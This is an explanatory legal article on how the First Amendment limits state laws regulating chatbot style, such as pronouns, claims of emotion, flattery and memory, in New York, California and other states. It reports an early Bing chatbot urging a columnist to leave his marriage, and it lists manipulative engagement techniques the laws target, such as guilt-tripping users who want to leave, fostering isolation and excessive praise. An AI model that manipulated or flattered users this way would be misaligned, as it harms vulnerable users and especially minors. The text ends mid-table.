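# Legal limits on government rules about the style and grammar of AI speech

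## What is a rule about AI style, and how do US courts test rules about speech?

A rule about AI style is a legal rule governing how a chatbot communicates, including its pronouns, its emotional tone, the opinions it presents as its own, and the character it plays. US legislators have begun writing such rules, often because they worry about children who treat a program as a friend. The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on a US statute that restricts a chatbot's tone or grammar, so lawyers on both sides argue from older cases about things such as advertisements, concerts, and video games.

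If a chatbot tells a teenager "I'm sorry you had a bad day", a legislature could regulate several features of that sentence. One is the pronoun. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a January 2026 bill, listed the use of "I", "my" and "me" to describe the chatbot among its "unsafe" features. Legislators dropped that clause, but the final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars outputs suggesting that the chatbot "experiences human emotions". "I'm sorry" arguably suggests that, though one could also read it as plain politeness. The final text also bars outputs implying a personal relationship with the user, so the sentence is more likely to violate it coming from "Mia, your best friend" than from a nameless assistant.

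### Four kinds of rule

Some rules require certain words. The usual example is a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A chatbot that gave this notice could still say that it was sorry.

Other rules forbid certain words, such as the pronoun "I", or certain content, such as claims to have feelings, opinions framed as the chatbot's own, and flattery.

A third kind of rule forbids chatbots from playing certain roles. The January bill in New York named romantic partner, friend, family member, coach and counselor. A chatbot can break such a rule without using a forbidden word. If it greets a user by a pet name and asks how the exam went, it is acting as a friend, whether or not it claims to be one.

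Finally, design rules govern how the system works behind the words. Under New York's final text, a chatbot may not draw on personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. So if Mia asked the next evening whether today had gone any better, recalling the earlier conversation might be unlawful even if the question itself was harmless. The text also bars outputs that put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

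The distinctions between these kinds of rules are not sharp, and legislators have a reason to blur them, because a rule about product design sounds less like censorship than a rule about words. New York's drafters put everything under the heading of "design features", but they defined most of those features by the chatbot's outputs. A court would probably look past the heading and ask what an operator, the business that makes the chatbot available, must change to comply.

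### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, composes a sentence such as "I'm sorry you had a bad day" piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. Nobody at the software company wrote the sentence in advance, but several people influence the result.

The developer first trains the model to predict large amounts of mostly human text, in which people say "I" and sympathize with each other. The developer then trains it further toward the conduct the developer wants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes this further training of Anthropic's model Claude as a set of "alignment" techniques that make it follow human values and intentions more reliably. Anthropic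 also gives the commercial version safeguards that watch for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

Written instructions also shape a model's style. A system prompt is standing text that the model receives before the user's first message, and it can set the tone of the whole conversation. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office to federal agencies, lists the points at which a vendor might shape a model's output: training, system prompts, content filters, and changes by companies that did not develop the model themselves. An operator works at that last point. For example, it can instruct a general-purpose model to be Mia, who is twenty-four, warm and a little shy. That character is the chatbot's persona. Users can also set the tone, for example by typing "talk to me the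 way my grandmother would."

Even then, the exact wording can vary. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) reports giving ChatGPT the same request on two consecutive days in April 2023, for a joke advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and getting two different texts. He also recalls that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and urged him to end his marriage, which its makers almost certainly did not want. This matters legally because a free-speech claim needs a person whose rights the rule restricts. That person could be the developer, the operator or the user, and it remains disputed whose speech a chatbot's output is.

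### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment restricts government at every level, from Congress to city councils, but not private companies. OpenAI could challenge an order from Ohio to train its models never to say "I", but users would have no constitutional grounds to complain if OpenAI chose to do so itself.

Courts also count as government. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement that contained factual errors about him. Alabama argued that the First Amendment did not apply to a suit between private parties. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a state exercises its power when its courts apply its law to punish speech. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, relies on the case to argue that damages suits over chatbot answers regulate speech. He writes for FIRE,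 an advocacy group that takes a broad view of free speech, but on this point he is describing settled law. It is harder to determine whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech at all.

Some speech is unprotected no matter who says it. Sunstein's list includes bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation and false commercial advertising, and he argues that such speech is also unprotected when it comes from an AI. A drug company that actually published his example of an aspirin advertisement would have no free-speech defense. Most of what style rules target is very different from the speech on that list. Sympathy, opinion and flattery are lawful between people, and a state that wants to bar chatbots from offering them has to justify the rule under one of the tests below or persuade a court that no protected speech is involved.

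### How courts test a speech rule

How US courts test a rule about speech depends largely on whether the rule applies because of what is said. If it does, as with a ban on chatbots that discuss elections, the rule is content-based. A content-neutral rule, such as a two-hour cap on any chatbot session, applies regardless of the message.

Courts are most suspicious of content-based rules that take sides, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination. Sunstein's example is a law forbidding bots to criticize the president. He thinks such a law would be invalid even if bots have no rights, because the people who would read their output do. A rule that appears to concern only presentation can also discriminate by viewpoint. In *Schacht v. United States* (1970), which Sunstein cites, the Supreme Court struck down a costume rule that kept actors from wearing a US military uniform in portrayals that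 discredited the armed forces.

Style rules are hard to classify under this scheme. A ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings takes no political side, and a state would say that it regulates only the manner of speaking, not the message. But an official has to consider what a chatbot's words mean to tell whether it has broken the ban, which is a reason to call the rule content-based.

Whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral usually determines which test a court applies. Content-based rules ordinarily face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Governments seldom pass this test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California failed to justify a ban on selling violent video games to minors. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the rule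 serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. New York City passed a test of this type in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), where it had required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician.

Courts apply a less strict test to rules about commercial speech, which is advertising and similar speech that proposes a transaction. The government may ban commercial speech entirely if it is misleading. An airline chatbot that says "Book today and save $40" is engaging in commercial speech. "I'm sorry you had a bad day", from a companion app with a monthly fee, probably isn't commercial speech, though a state might argue that the sympathy is meant to sell the subscription.

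The First Amendment also limits compelled speech, which the government requires a private party to make or carry. The classic case is *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a public school could not make pupils salute the flag. A law that makes a chatbot announce that it is a machine also compels speech, but courts may apply a test that is much easier for the government to meet. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, such as a lawyer's notice that clients who lose may still owe court costs.

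A challenger must also decide how much of a law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, an operator asks the court to block the law only in its own situation. For example, the maker of a story game might want its chatbot to keep playing a pirate. In a facial challenge, the operator argues that the law is invalid in general. Winning a facial challenge brings broader relief but is harder, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court required challengers to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. If a rule covers companion apps, homework tutors and search assistants alike, the challenger would need a good deal of evidence about products it doesn't make.

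Overbreadth is one ground for a facial challenge. A law is overbroad if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech that the government may restrict. The Business Council (2026), a New York business lobby, made this type of complaint about the pronoun clause, which it thought would cover a shopping assistant that tells a customer "I found three options for you". The January bill exempted chatbots made available solely for customer service or product information, which weakens the example. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot that gave the same answer to a sixteen-year-old, because the exemption would not have covered it.

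Vagueness is a separate defect, in which a law is too unclear for people to know what it forbids. Sunstein suggests that even a law forbidding AI to produce "speech that is unprotected by the First Amendment" might be too vague, because the doctrine is too complex for anyone to follow safely under threat of criminal punishment. The problem is simpler in style rules such as New York's, whose final text forbids "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either word, so a developer has to guess whether "Great question!" is a violation.

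### When the government is the speaker or the buyer

These tests apply when the government regulates other people's speech. The government may choose its own words when it speaks for itself, so a state tax office can give its chatbot any style it likes, including one that never says "I". The government has similar freedom, within limits, over what it buys.

The federal government used that freedom on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. The models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily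 see them. A law imposing the second condition on every chatbot in the country would look very much like viewpoint discrimination, because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" it covers. The order does not go that far, and it states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market.

Vought's December 2025 memo turned the order into contract terms. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints about biased outputs. An agency that wants more may ask about system prompts, particularly the instructions for how the model should respond when the facts are contradictory or open to interpretation.

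By the autumn of 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had softened its standard clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency had mostly removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedded partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and their models "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This requirement to hedge is itself a style rule. The agency kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

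The Anthropic litigation concerns how far the government's freedom as a buyer goes. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued its position in public. The administration then labeled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor, but that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That court does not hear appeals from California's district courts, so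 its decision did not by itself overturn the August order.

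## Which laws already regulate how chatbots talk?

The earliest US chatbot laws aimed to stop people from mistaking a program for a human. They required a notice or punished certain lies about being human, and did not regulate the rest of the conversation. In 2026 several states also tried to keep children from becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, and began to regulate praise, romance and how a chatbot says goodbye. These statutes bind private companies in their dealings with the public, so a state cannot defend them by citing its freedom as a buyer of software.

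### Notices in sales, elections and services

The oldest of these laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), prohibits using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity, but only when the person using it also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Disclosing that the account is a bot is a complete defense. The statute defines a bot as an automated online "account", which fits the fake social media profiles of that period better than a conversational assistant. If the companion persona Mia told a user that she was a real woman, her operator would probably not violate the law unless the lie helped to sell something or win a vote.

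The statute has no penalty of its own, so anyone enforcing it would have to rely on other law, mainly California's general ban on unlawful business practices. A 2025 bill to revise the statute, AB 410, passed the Assembly but stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024 and which legislators narrowed a year later, requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to say so when a consumer clearly asks. Licensed professionals must disclose this without being asked in high-risk dealings, such as personalized medical or financial advice. A separate 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI before a user's first session, when the user returns after more than a week away, and whenever the user asks.

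Maine's 2025 law, LD 1727, applies to any business that uses a chatbot in trade with consumers. If a reasonable consumer might think a human is answering, the business must clearly notify the consumer that this is not the case. Unlike California's 2018 law, it doesn't require proof of intent to deceive, so a business that labels its chatbot poorly could violate it by accident.

### New York and California turn to companions

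New York's Article 47, in force since November 5, 2025, covers a different kind of product, the AI companion. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines a system as an AI companion only if it simulates a sustained relationship by doing three things: remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Mia does all three, but an assistant that remembers a user's job and never asks how he is feeling may fall outside the law.

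New York requires operators of AI companions to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Under Public.Law's text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the notice is required at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Operators may choose their own wording and may speak the notice or write it. They must notify even users who already know the companion is software. The companion must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal remarks and referring the user to a crisis service, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025).

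Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on October 13, 2025. The law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, as systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", so it could include a general-purpose chatbot whose maker never marketed it as a friend. Its notice rule for adults is narrower than New York's because it applies only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. An operator that puts a large "AI" label on Mia's profile could argue that it owes adults no further notice.

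California's notice that a chatbot is not human is unconditional when the operator knows the user is a minor. Every three hours, the chatbot must also repeat the notice and remind the minor to take a break. The operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. It must also warn all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". That warning is closer to a judgment than the statement that the chatbot is a machine, which could matter if an operator challenges the warning as compelled speech.

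Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that same month. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) summarizes it as a ban on offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) describes a much broader original version, which would have made developers classify their systems by the potential harm to children and get a parent's written consent before training on a child's data. Newsom objected that even the narrowed bill was so broad that it might effectively ban minors from using conversational bots, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Almost any language model can produce a harmful sentence under some prompt, so a test based on capability is very hard to pass.

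### Affection, praise and parting

States went further in 2026, mostly by requiring operators to take measures against particular kinds of talk, without banning the product. Washington and Oregon acted first, in March. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) groups both states' laws with California's SB 243, but their rules on wording go well beyond it.

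The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" in chatbots that serve minors. It lists eight:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to build attachment or prolong use
- mimicking a romantic partner
- acting distressed, lonely or abandoned when the user wants to leave
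- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging secrecy toward parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship

If a fifteen-year-old types "I have to go, I've got homework" and Mia answers "Already? I'll be so lonely," the reply fits the fourth item almost exactly. "Great essay!" is harder to classify. Praise counts only if it is "excessive" and someone designed it to foster attachment or prolong use, and the statute does not distinguish excessive praise from ordinary encouragement. An operator would also have to work out who "designed" a compliment that the model composed by itself. The most likely evidence of design would be the system prompt, or training records showing that the company rewarded the model for keeping people online.

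The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), enacted in May, repeats Washington's list of techniques with small changes. Most importantly, Connecticut covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction", while Washington's definition refers to techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship". A homework chatbot that flirts might fall outside Connecticut's list if its makers never considered session length, though the state's separate ban on romantic or erotic interaction with minors would still apply.

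Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) require operators to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from making statements to minors that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. Under both statutes, these statements include explicit claims to be "sentient or human", simulated emotional dependence, and romantic or sexual innuendo.

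The word "including" makes the rule ambiguous. If Mia tells a teenager "I'm an AI, and I need you", no reasonable person would think Mia is human. The statement is still forbidden as simulated emotional dependence if legislators meant the listed statements to count in every case, but not if they count only when they would fool somebody. The narrower reading is easier to defend under the First Amendment because it confines the rule to deception, and courts often prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem. But under that reading, the rule would prohibit little once a chatbot had said it was an AI.

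Oregon has two rules that Nebraska lacks. One, much like Washington's, covers messages that make users feel guilty for leaving a conversation. The other covers material misrepresentations to a minor about the chatbot's "identity, capabilities or training data". A language model often has no reliable information about its own training data, so an operator may find it safest to make the chatbot decline questions about it.

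Nebraska's law covers more products than Oregon's. It applies to any publicly available service that "primarily simulates human conversation", whether or not the service forms a relationship with anyone. It exempts customer service bots, voice assistants and tools for a narrow topic, among others. An algebra tutor would probably be exempt, but a general chatbot would not.

Connecticut's definition has drawn the strongest criticism for breadth. DLA Piper thinks that it covers every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers, and that the law "may function as a ban" on providing chatbots to minors, because nobody can fully prevent a language model from producing certain outputs. The claim about breadth is persuasive, since a chatbot with a memory can arguably "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The claim about a ban probably goes too far. Unlike the bill that Newsom vetoed,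 Connecticut's law requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", so an occasional failure should not put a company that follows good practice in violation.

Most of these wording rules protect only minors, but Washington and Connecticut also forbid companion chatbots to claim to be human when they talk to adults. Both states also ban any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice that the chatbot is a machine. Neither makes an exception for fiction. An adult who asks Mia to play a nurse in wartime London, and then asks in character whether she is real, could get an answer that violates the statute even though nobody is deceived. An operator might argue that "reasonable measures" do not include interrupting a story the user requested. Until a court agrees, a cautious company may have the chatbot step out of character.

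Washington's legislators also seem to have expected a lawsuit. They declared in the statute that, unlike social media and video games, companion chatbots are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". California lost *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* over video games, so a state defending a chatbot law will want to distinguish chatbots from video games. Courts give such findings some weight but do not have to accept them.

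Tennessee's SB 1580 is much shorter and forbids only claims that an AI system is or can act as a qualified mental health professional. Governor Bill Lee signed it on April 1, according to LexBlog (2026), a network of legal blogs. New York's S9051, the bill on unsafe companion features for minors, regulates tone more than any of these laws.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The notice intervals look similar from state to state, but the consequences of breaking the rules do not.

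| Law | Who must comply | Required notice and timing | Forbidden words | Penalty and who can sue | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot to sell or to influence votes | Disclosure that it is a bot, as a defense; no set interval | Deception about its artificial identity | No penalty of its own | July 1, 2019 |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Businesses using generative AI with consumers | That it is AI, on request; unprompted in licensed professionals' high-risk dealings | None | Up to $2,500 per violation; state consumer agency | May 1, 2024; amended 2025 |
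| Maine LD 1727 | Businesses dealing with consumers | That no human is answering, if a consumer might be misled; no set interval | None | Remedies for unfair trade practices; attorney general and injured consumers | September 24, 2025 |
| New York Article 47 | Operators of AI companions | Not a human: at the start, then every 3 hours | None | Up to $15,000 per day; attorney general | November 5, 2025 |
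| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Not a human, if a user would be misled; always for known minors, with a reminder every 3 hours | Telling minors to engage in sexual conduct | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher; injured people | January 1, 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Operators of AI companion chatbots | Not a human: at the start, then every 3 hours, or hourly for minors | Claims to be human; with minors, suggestive talk and eight "manipulative" techniques | Consumer protection remedies; attorney general and injured people | January 1, 2027 |
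| Oregon SB 1546 | Operators of AI companions | Not a human, if a user would be misled; always for minors, with a reminder every 3 hours | With minors, claims to be "sentient or human", simulated dependence or romance, guilt at parting | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher; injured people | January 1, 2027 |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Operators of public conversational AI | That it is AI: for minors, always visible, or at the start and every 3 hours; for others, if misled | With minors, claims to be "sentient or human", simulated dependence or romance | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator; attorney general | July 1, 2027 |
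| Tennessee SB 1580 | Developers and deployers of AI | None | Claims that the AI is a qualified mental health professional | Private suits | July 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut PA 26-15 | Operators of AI companions | That it is AI, if a user would be misled: always visible, or at the start and every 3 hours, or hourly for minors | Claims to be human; with minors, romance and eight "manipulative" techniques | Remedies for unfair trade practices; attorney general only | January 1, 2027 |

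Because Oregon's law and California's SB 243 allow private suits, they expose a large operator to more liability than $1,000 per violation might suggest. Neither statute defines what counts as one violation. If each offending message counts, an operator that sent twenty to each of ten thousand teenagers could owe $200 million, provided that every plaintiff could show an injury. Nebraska's cap would limit the same operator's civil penalties to $500,000, although the attorney general could also seek actual damages. In New York, a year of continuous violation could cost about $5.5 million at the maximum daily rate in the New York State Senate's *Section 1703*.

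Washington's chatbot statute treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets injured people sue. LexBlog notes that there are no statutory damages, so a family suing because a chatbot was too affectionate with their teenager would have to prove an actual loss, which is difficult.

The states also differ on how much an operator must know about a user's age. California's SB 243 protects users whom the operator "knows" to be minors. Oregon and Connecticut also protect users the operator has reason to believe are minors, and Washington adds anyone using a chatbot aimed at minors. Nebraska requires actual knowledge or "reasonable certainty". The less an operator must know for the rules to apply, the more reason it has to check everyone's age or make Mia equally reserved with all users. The second option would deny adults a style of conversation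 that no legislature has forbidden them.

### California's law of September 2026

Newsom signed another chatbot law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits the time minors may spend with chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. An operator whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm must alert the user's parents, and could face liability for failing to act. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

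The company and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had earlier pursued a ballot initiative but dropped it in favor of ordinary legislation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The analysis describes SB 1119, as it stood in the summer, as a package of age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, privacy rules and limits on content. GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) summarized its twin bill, AB 2023, on September 1. That version required annual assessments, starting July 1, 2027, of how a chatbot's design and operation could harm children, and public reports by the attorney general from 2028.

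Audits and time limits don't regulate a chatbot's tone, but the legislators behind the bills had also wanted language rules. In a press release on the California State Senate's website, they announced a prohibition on "manipulative or dehumanizing language", though legislators kept amending the bills afterwards. SB 1119 cleared the Assembly on August 31 with provisions that amend SB 243's notice section and add a new chapter to the state's business code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). California statutes ordinarily take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, unless the text sets another date.

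### Two bills that went further

Tennessee's SB 1493, which did not become law, would have regulated tone through criminal law. As introduced, the bill made it a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries at least fifteen years in prison, to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, act as a companion, or simulate a human being. A developer who trained a model to answer a sad user with "I'm sorry you had a bad day" would have risked prosecution.

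At the federal level, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original text would bar minors from companion chatbots and require operators to verify every user's age. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to state that it is an AI and not a human at the start of each conversation and every thirty minutes, six times as often as most state laws require for adults. Violators could face fines of up to $100,000. Congress had not enacted the bill as of early December 2026.

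### Europe and China

The European Union's closest equivalent to the state notice laws is Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since August 2, 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that users learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article does not require later reminders or restrict affection or praise. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. Extreme forms of the guilt-tripping that Washington targets might qualify, but an ordinary "I'll miss you" almost certainly would not.

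China regulates the relationship between chatbots and their users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI interaction in December 2025, and the final interim measures took effect on July 15, 2026. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after two hours of continuous use. The measures also ban emotional manipulation and prohibit providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

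The First Amendment does not constrain the EU or China. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does protect freedom of expression, however, and the Court of Justice can annul a law that restricts it more than a legitimate aim requires. This proportionality test leaves more room for regulating businesses than strict scrutiny does, and a one-time notice would very likely pass it. Article 35 of China's constitution also guarantees freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a regulation for violating it. A company that thinks the Chinese rules go too far can lobby the regulator or change its product.

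## What does New York's law forbid a chatbot to say to minors?

New York's S9051, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, forbids chatbots to flatter minors, claim human emotions or present opinions as their own. It allows chatbots to call themselves "I" when talking to minors, which the bill's first version would have prohibited. The law adds Article 48 to the state's General Business Law, following Article 47, the 2025 law on AI companions.

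Under the enacted text, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1, 2027, a date Bot Mutiny could not reconcile with the text. Hochul's approval memo may explain the difference, since New York governors often sign a bill after legislators agree to amend it in the next session.

### How the pronoun clause disappeared

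Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill on January 27, 2026, after developing it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media. Her announcement, the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, named pronouns among the targets. The New York State Senate's January text listed the pronoun clause among ways to "simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship". The word "including" introduced the list, so the more natural reading is that every "I" counted as doing so. An operator could still have argued that "I" counted only where it helped to simulate companionship, and that a weather bot could therefore say "I don't have data for Tuesday."

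The first amended version, New York State Senate print 9051-A, does not contain the clause. That amendment dates to May 11, 2026, according to the bill's history in FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026).

The same amendment removed individuals' right to sue. Under the January text, anyone injured by a violation could have sought punitive damages. If a user had self-harmed after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the defendant proved otherwise. Only the attorney general can enforce the final law. It still defines "responsible party", the January text's term for the parties that individuals could sue, although no other provision now uses the term. Families can still bring ordinary lawsuits. Brinsa (2026) notes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop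 Pretending to Care* that Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI.

Business lobbyists had asked for both changes. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo dated May 9, objected that a ban on "I" would "fundamentally break natural language interaction", and called enforcement by the attorney general alone "more appropriate". The amendment followed two days later. Lobbying probably played some part, though two days is a short time to redraft a bill, and the amended text gives no reasons. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that backed the bill, later praised legislators who "refused to let Big Tech write the rules", although the industry had got what it wanted on pronouns and private lawsuits.

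The May amendment made the bill stricter in other respects. The January text covered flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, and the amendment deleted that condition. It also made flattery, opinions and the other items separate prohibitions, where they had been listed as ways to simulate companionship. Finally, it added a clause on deceiving minors about what a chatbot is.

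A second amendment on June 1 removed developers from the list of responsible parties, exempted some research and technical tools, and replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion". The Senate passed this version unanimously on June 4, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*, and the Assembly did the same the next day.

### Which chatbots the law covers

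Despite the new name, the definition barely changed. A "covered AI companion" is any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That describes general-purpose assistants as well as Mia, though no court has yet interpreted the definition. The bill's supporters wanted it to be broad. Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet for legislators, argued that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and that both can cause the same kinds of harm.

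The New York State Senate's final text exempts a chatbot whose only purpose is to serve customers or describe a company's products, to help with research, technical problems or efficiency, or to support a business's internal work. Except for internal systems, a chatbot is exempt only if it cannot answer questions on other subjects. This condition is hard to meet because users can often get a language model to discuss other subjects. If a student gets a coding assistant to discuss her prom dress, the assistant's operator may lose the exemption. The text has no separate exemption for schools or tutoring services.

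An operator must withhold the forbidden features from users it knows to be minors and from anyone whose age it has not checked, including adults.

### What the clauses forbid

A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character "that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". This applies even if the user knows that she is talking to software. For example, if a ninth-grader asks a chatbot to play Juliet for an English assignment, the performance appears to violate the law because Juliet is a fictional human. The January bill would have barred all fictional characters, while the final text allows some, such as a robot without feelings.

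The law forbids a chatbot from "stating or implying" that it has a personal or professional relationship with a minor, or that it is an authority figure. "I'm your best friend" is a clear violation. "As your tutor, I'd like you to redo problem four" probably is too, since it implies a professional relationship and perhaps authority. The company could delete "as your tutor", but a chatbot that assigns exercises and marks them might still imply the role.

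New York's law forbids a chatbot to give minors outputs "framed as" its personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the minor asks for them. Because the ban depends on framing, the chatbot may apparently give the same judgment in an impersonal form. This part of the law would therefore regulate grammar even without the clause on pronouns.

A chatbot may not "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The text does not define how much praise is too much.

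A chatbot may not **bring up the user's emotions** except as "a direct response to a user prompt". Opening a conversation with "How are you feeling today?" violates this rule. If a teenager writes that she is sad, asking why is probably a direct response. The answer is less clear if she writes only that nobody sat with her at lunch, and the chatbot replies "That sounds lonely." Article 47's protocol for suicidal remarks still applies, so an operator would have a strong argument that a question about the user's safety is a direct response to a worrying hint. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, pointed out that Article 47 uses unsolicited emotional questions to define an AI companion. New York now forbids companions to ask minors those questions.

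**Memory.** The twelve-hour rule covers information about the user's health or well-being and "matters personal to the user". It restricts only the use of that information, although Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about minors' health, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot may be unable to use the earlier message to warn her. The clause applies only to information "acquired from the user", so a chatbot could probably still rely on an allergy that a parent had entered in the settings.

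**Deception about sentience.** The law forbids outputs that deceive minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". An output counts as deceptive if it has a "capacity or tendency to deceive", even if only "credulous and unthinking minors" would believe it. A joke about secretly being alive could therefore violate the clause even if most sixteen-year-olds would get it. The wording closely follows the test that New York courts use in consumer fraud cases. The clause also treats non-sentience as a settled fact. If a student asked whether machines could be conscious and a chatbot answered "Philosophers disagree, and that includes systems like me", the attorney general could argue that the answer was deceptive. The operator could reply that describing a debate deceives nobody.

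The remaining clauses cover promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; and sexually explicit material. The attorney general may also forbid, by regulation, other design features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

### Four sentences under two texts

Suppose that a general-purpose chatbot sends each of these sentences to a sixteen-year-old whose age the operator knows.

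| Sentence | January 2026 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| "I found three options for you" | Forbidden: uses "I" | Allowed |
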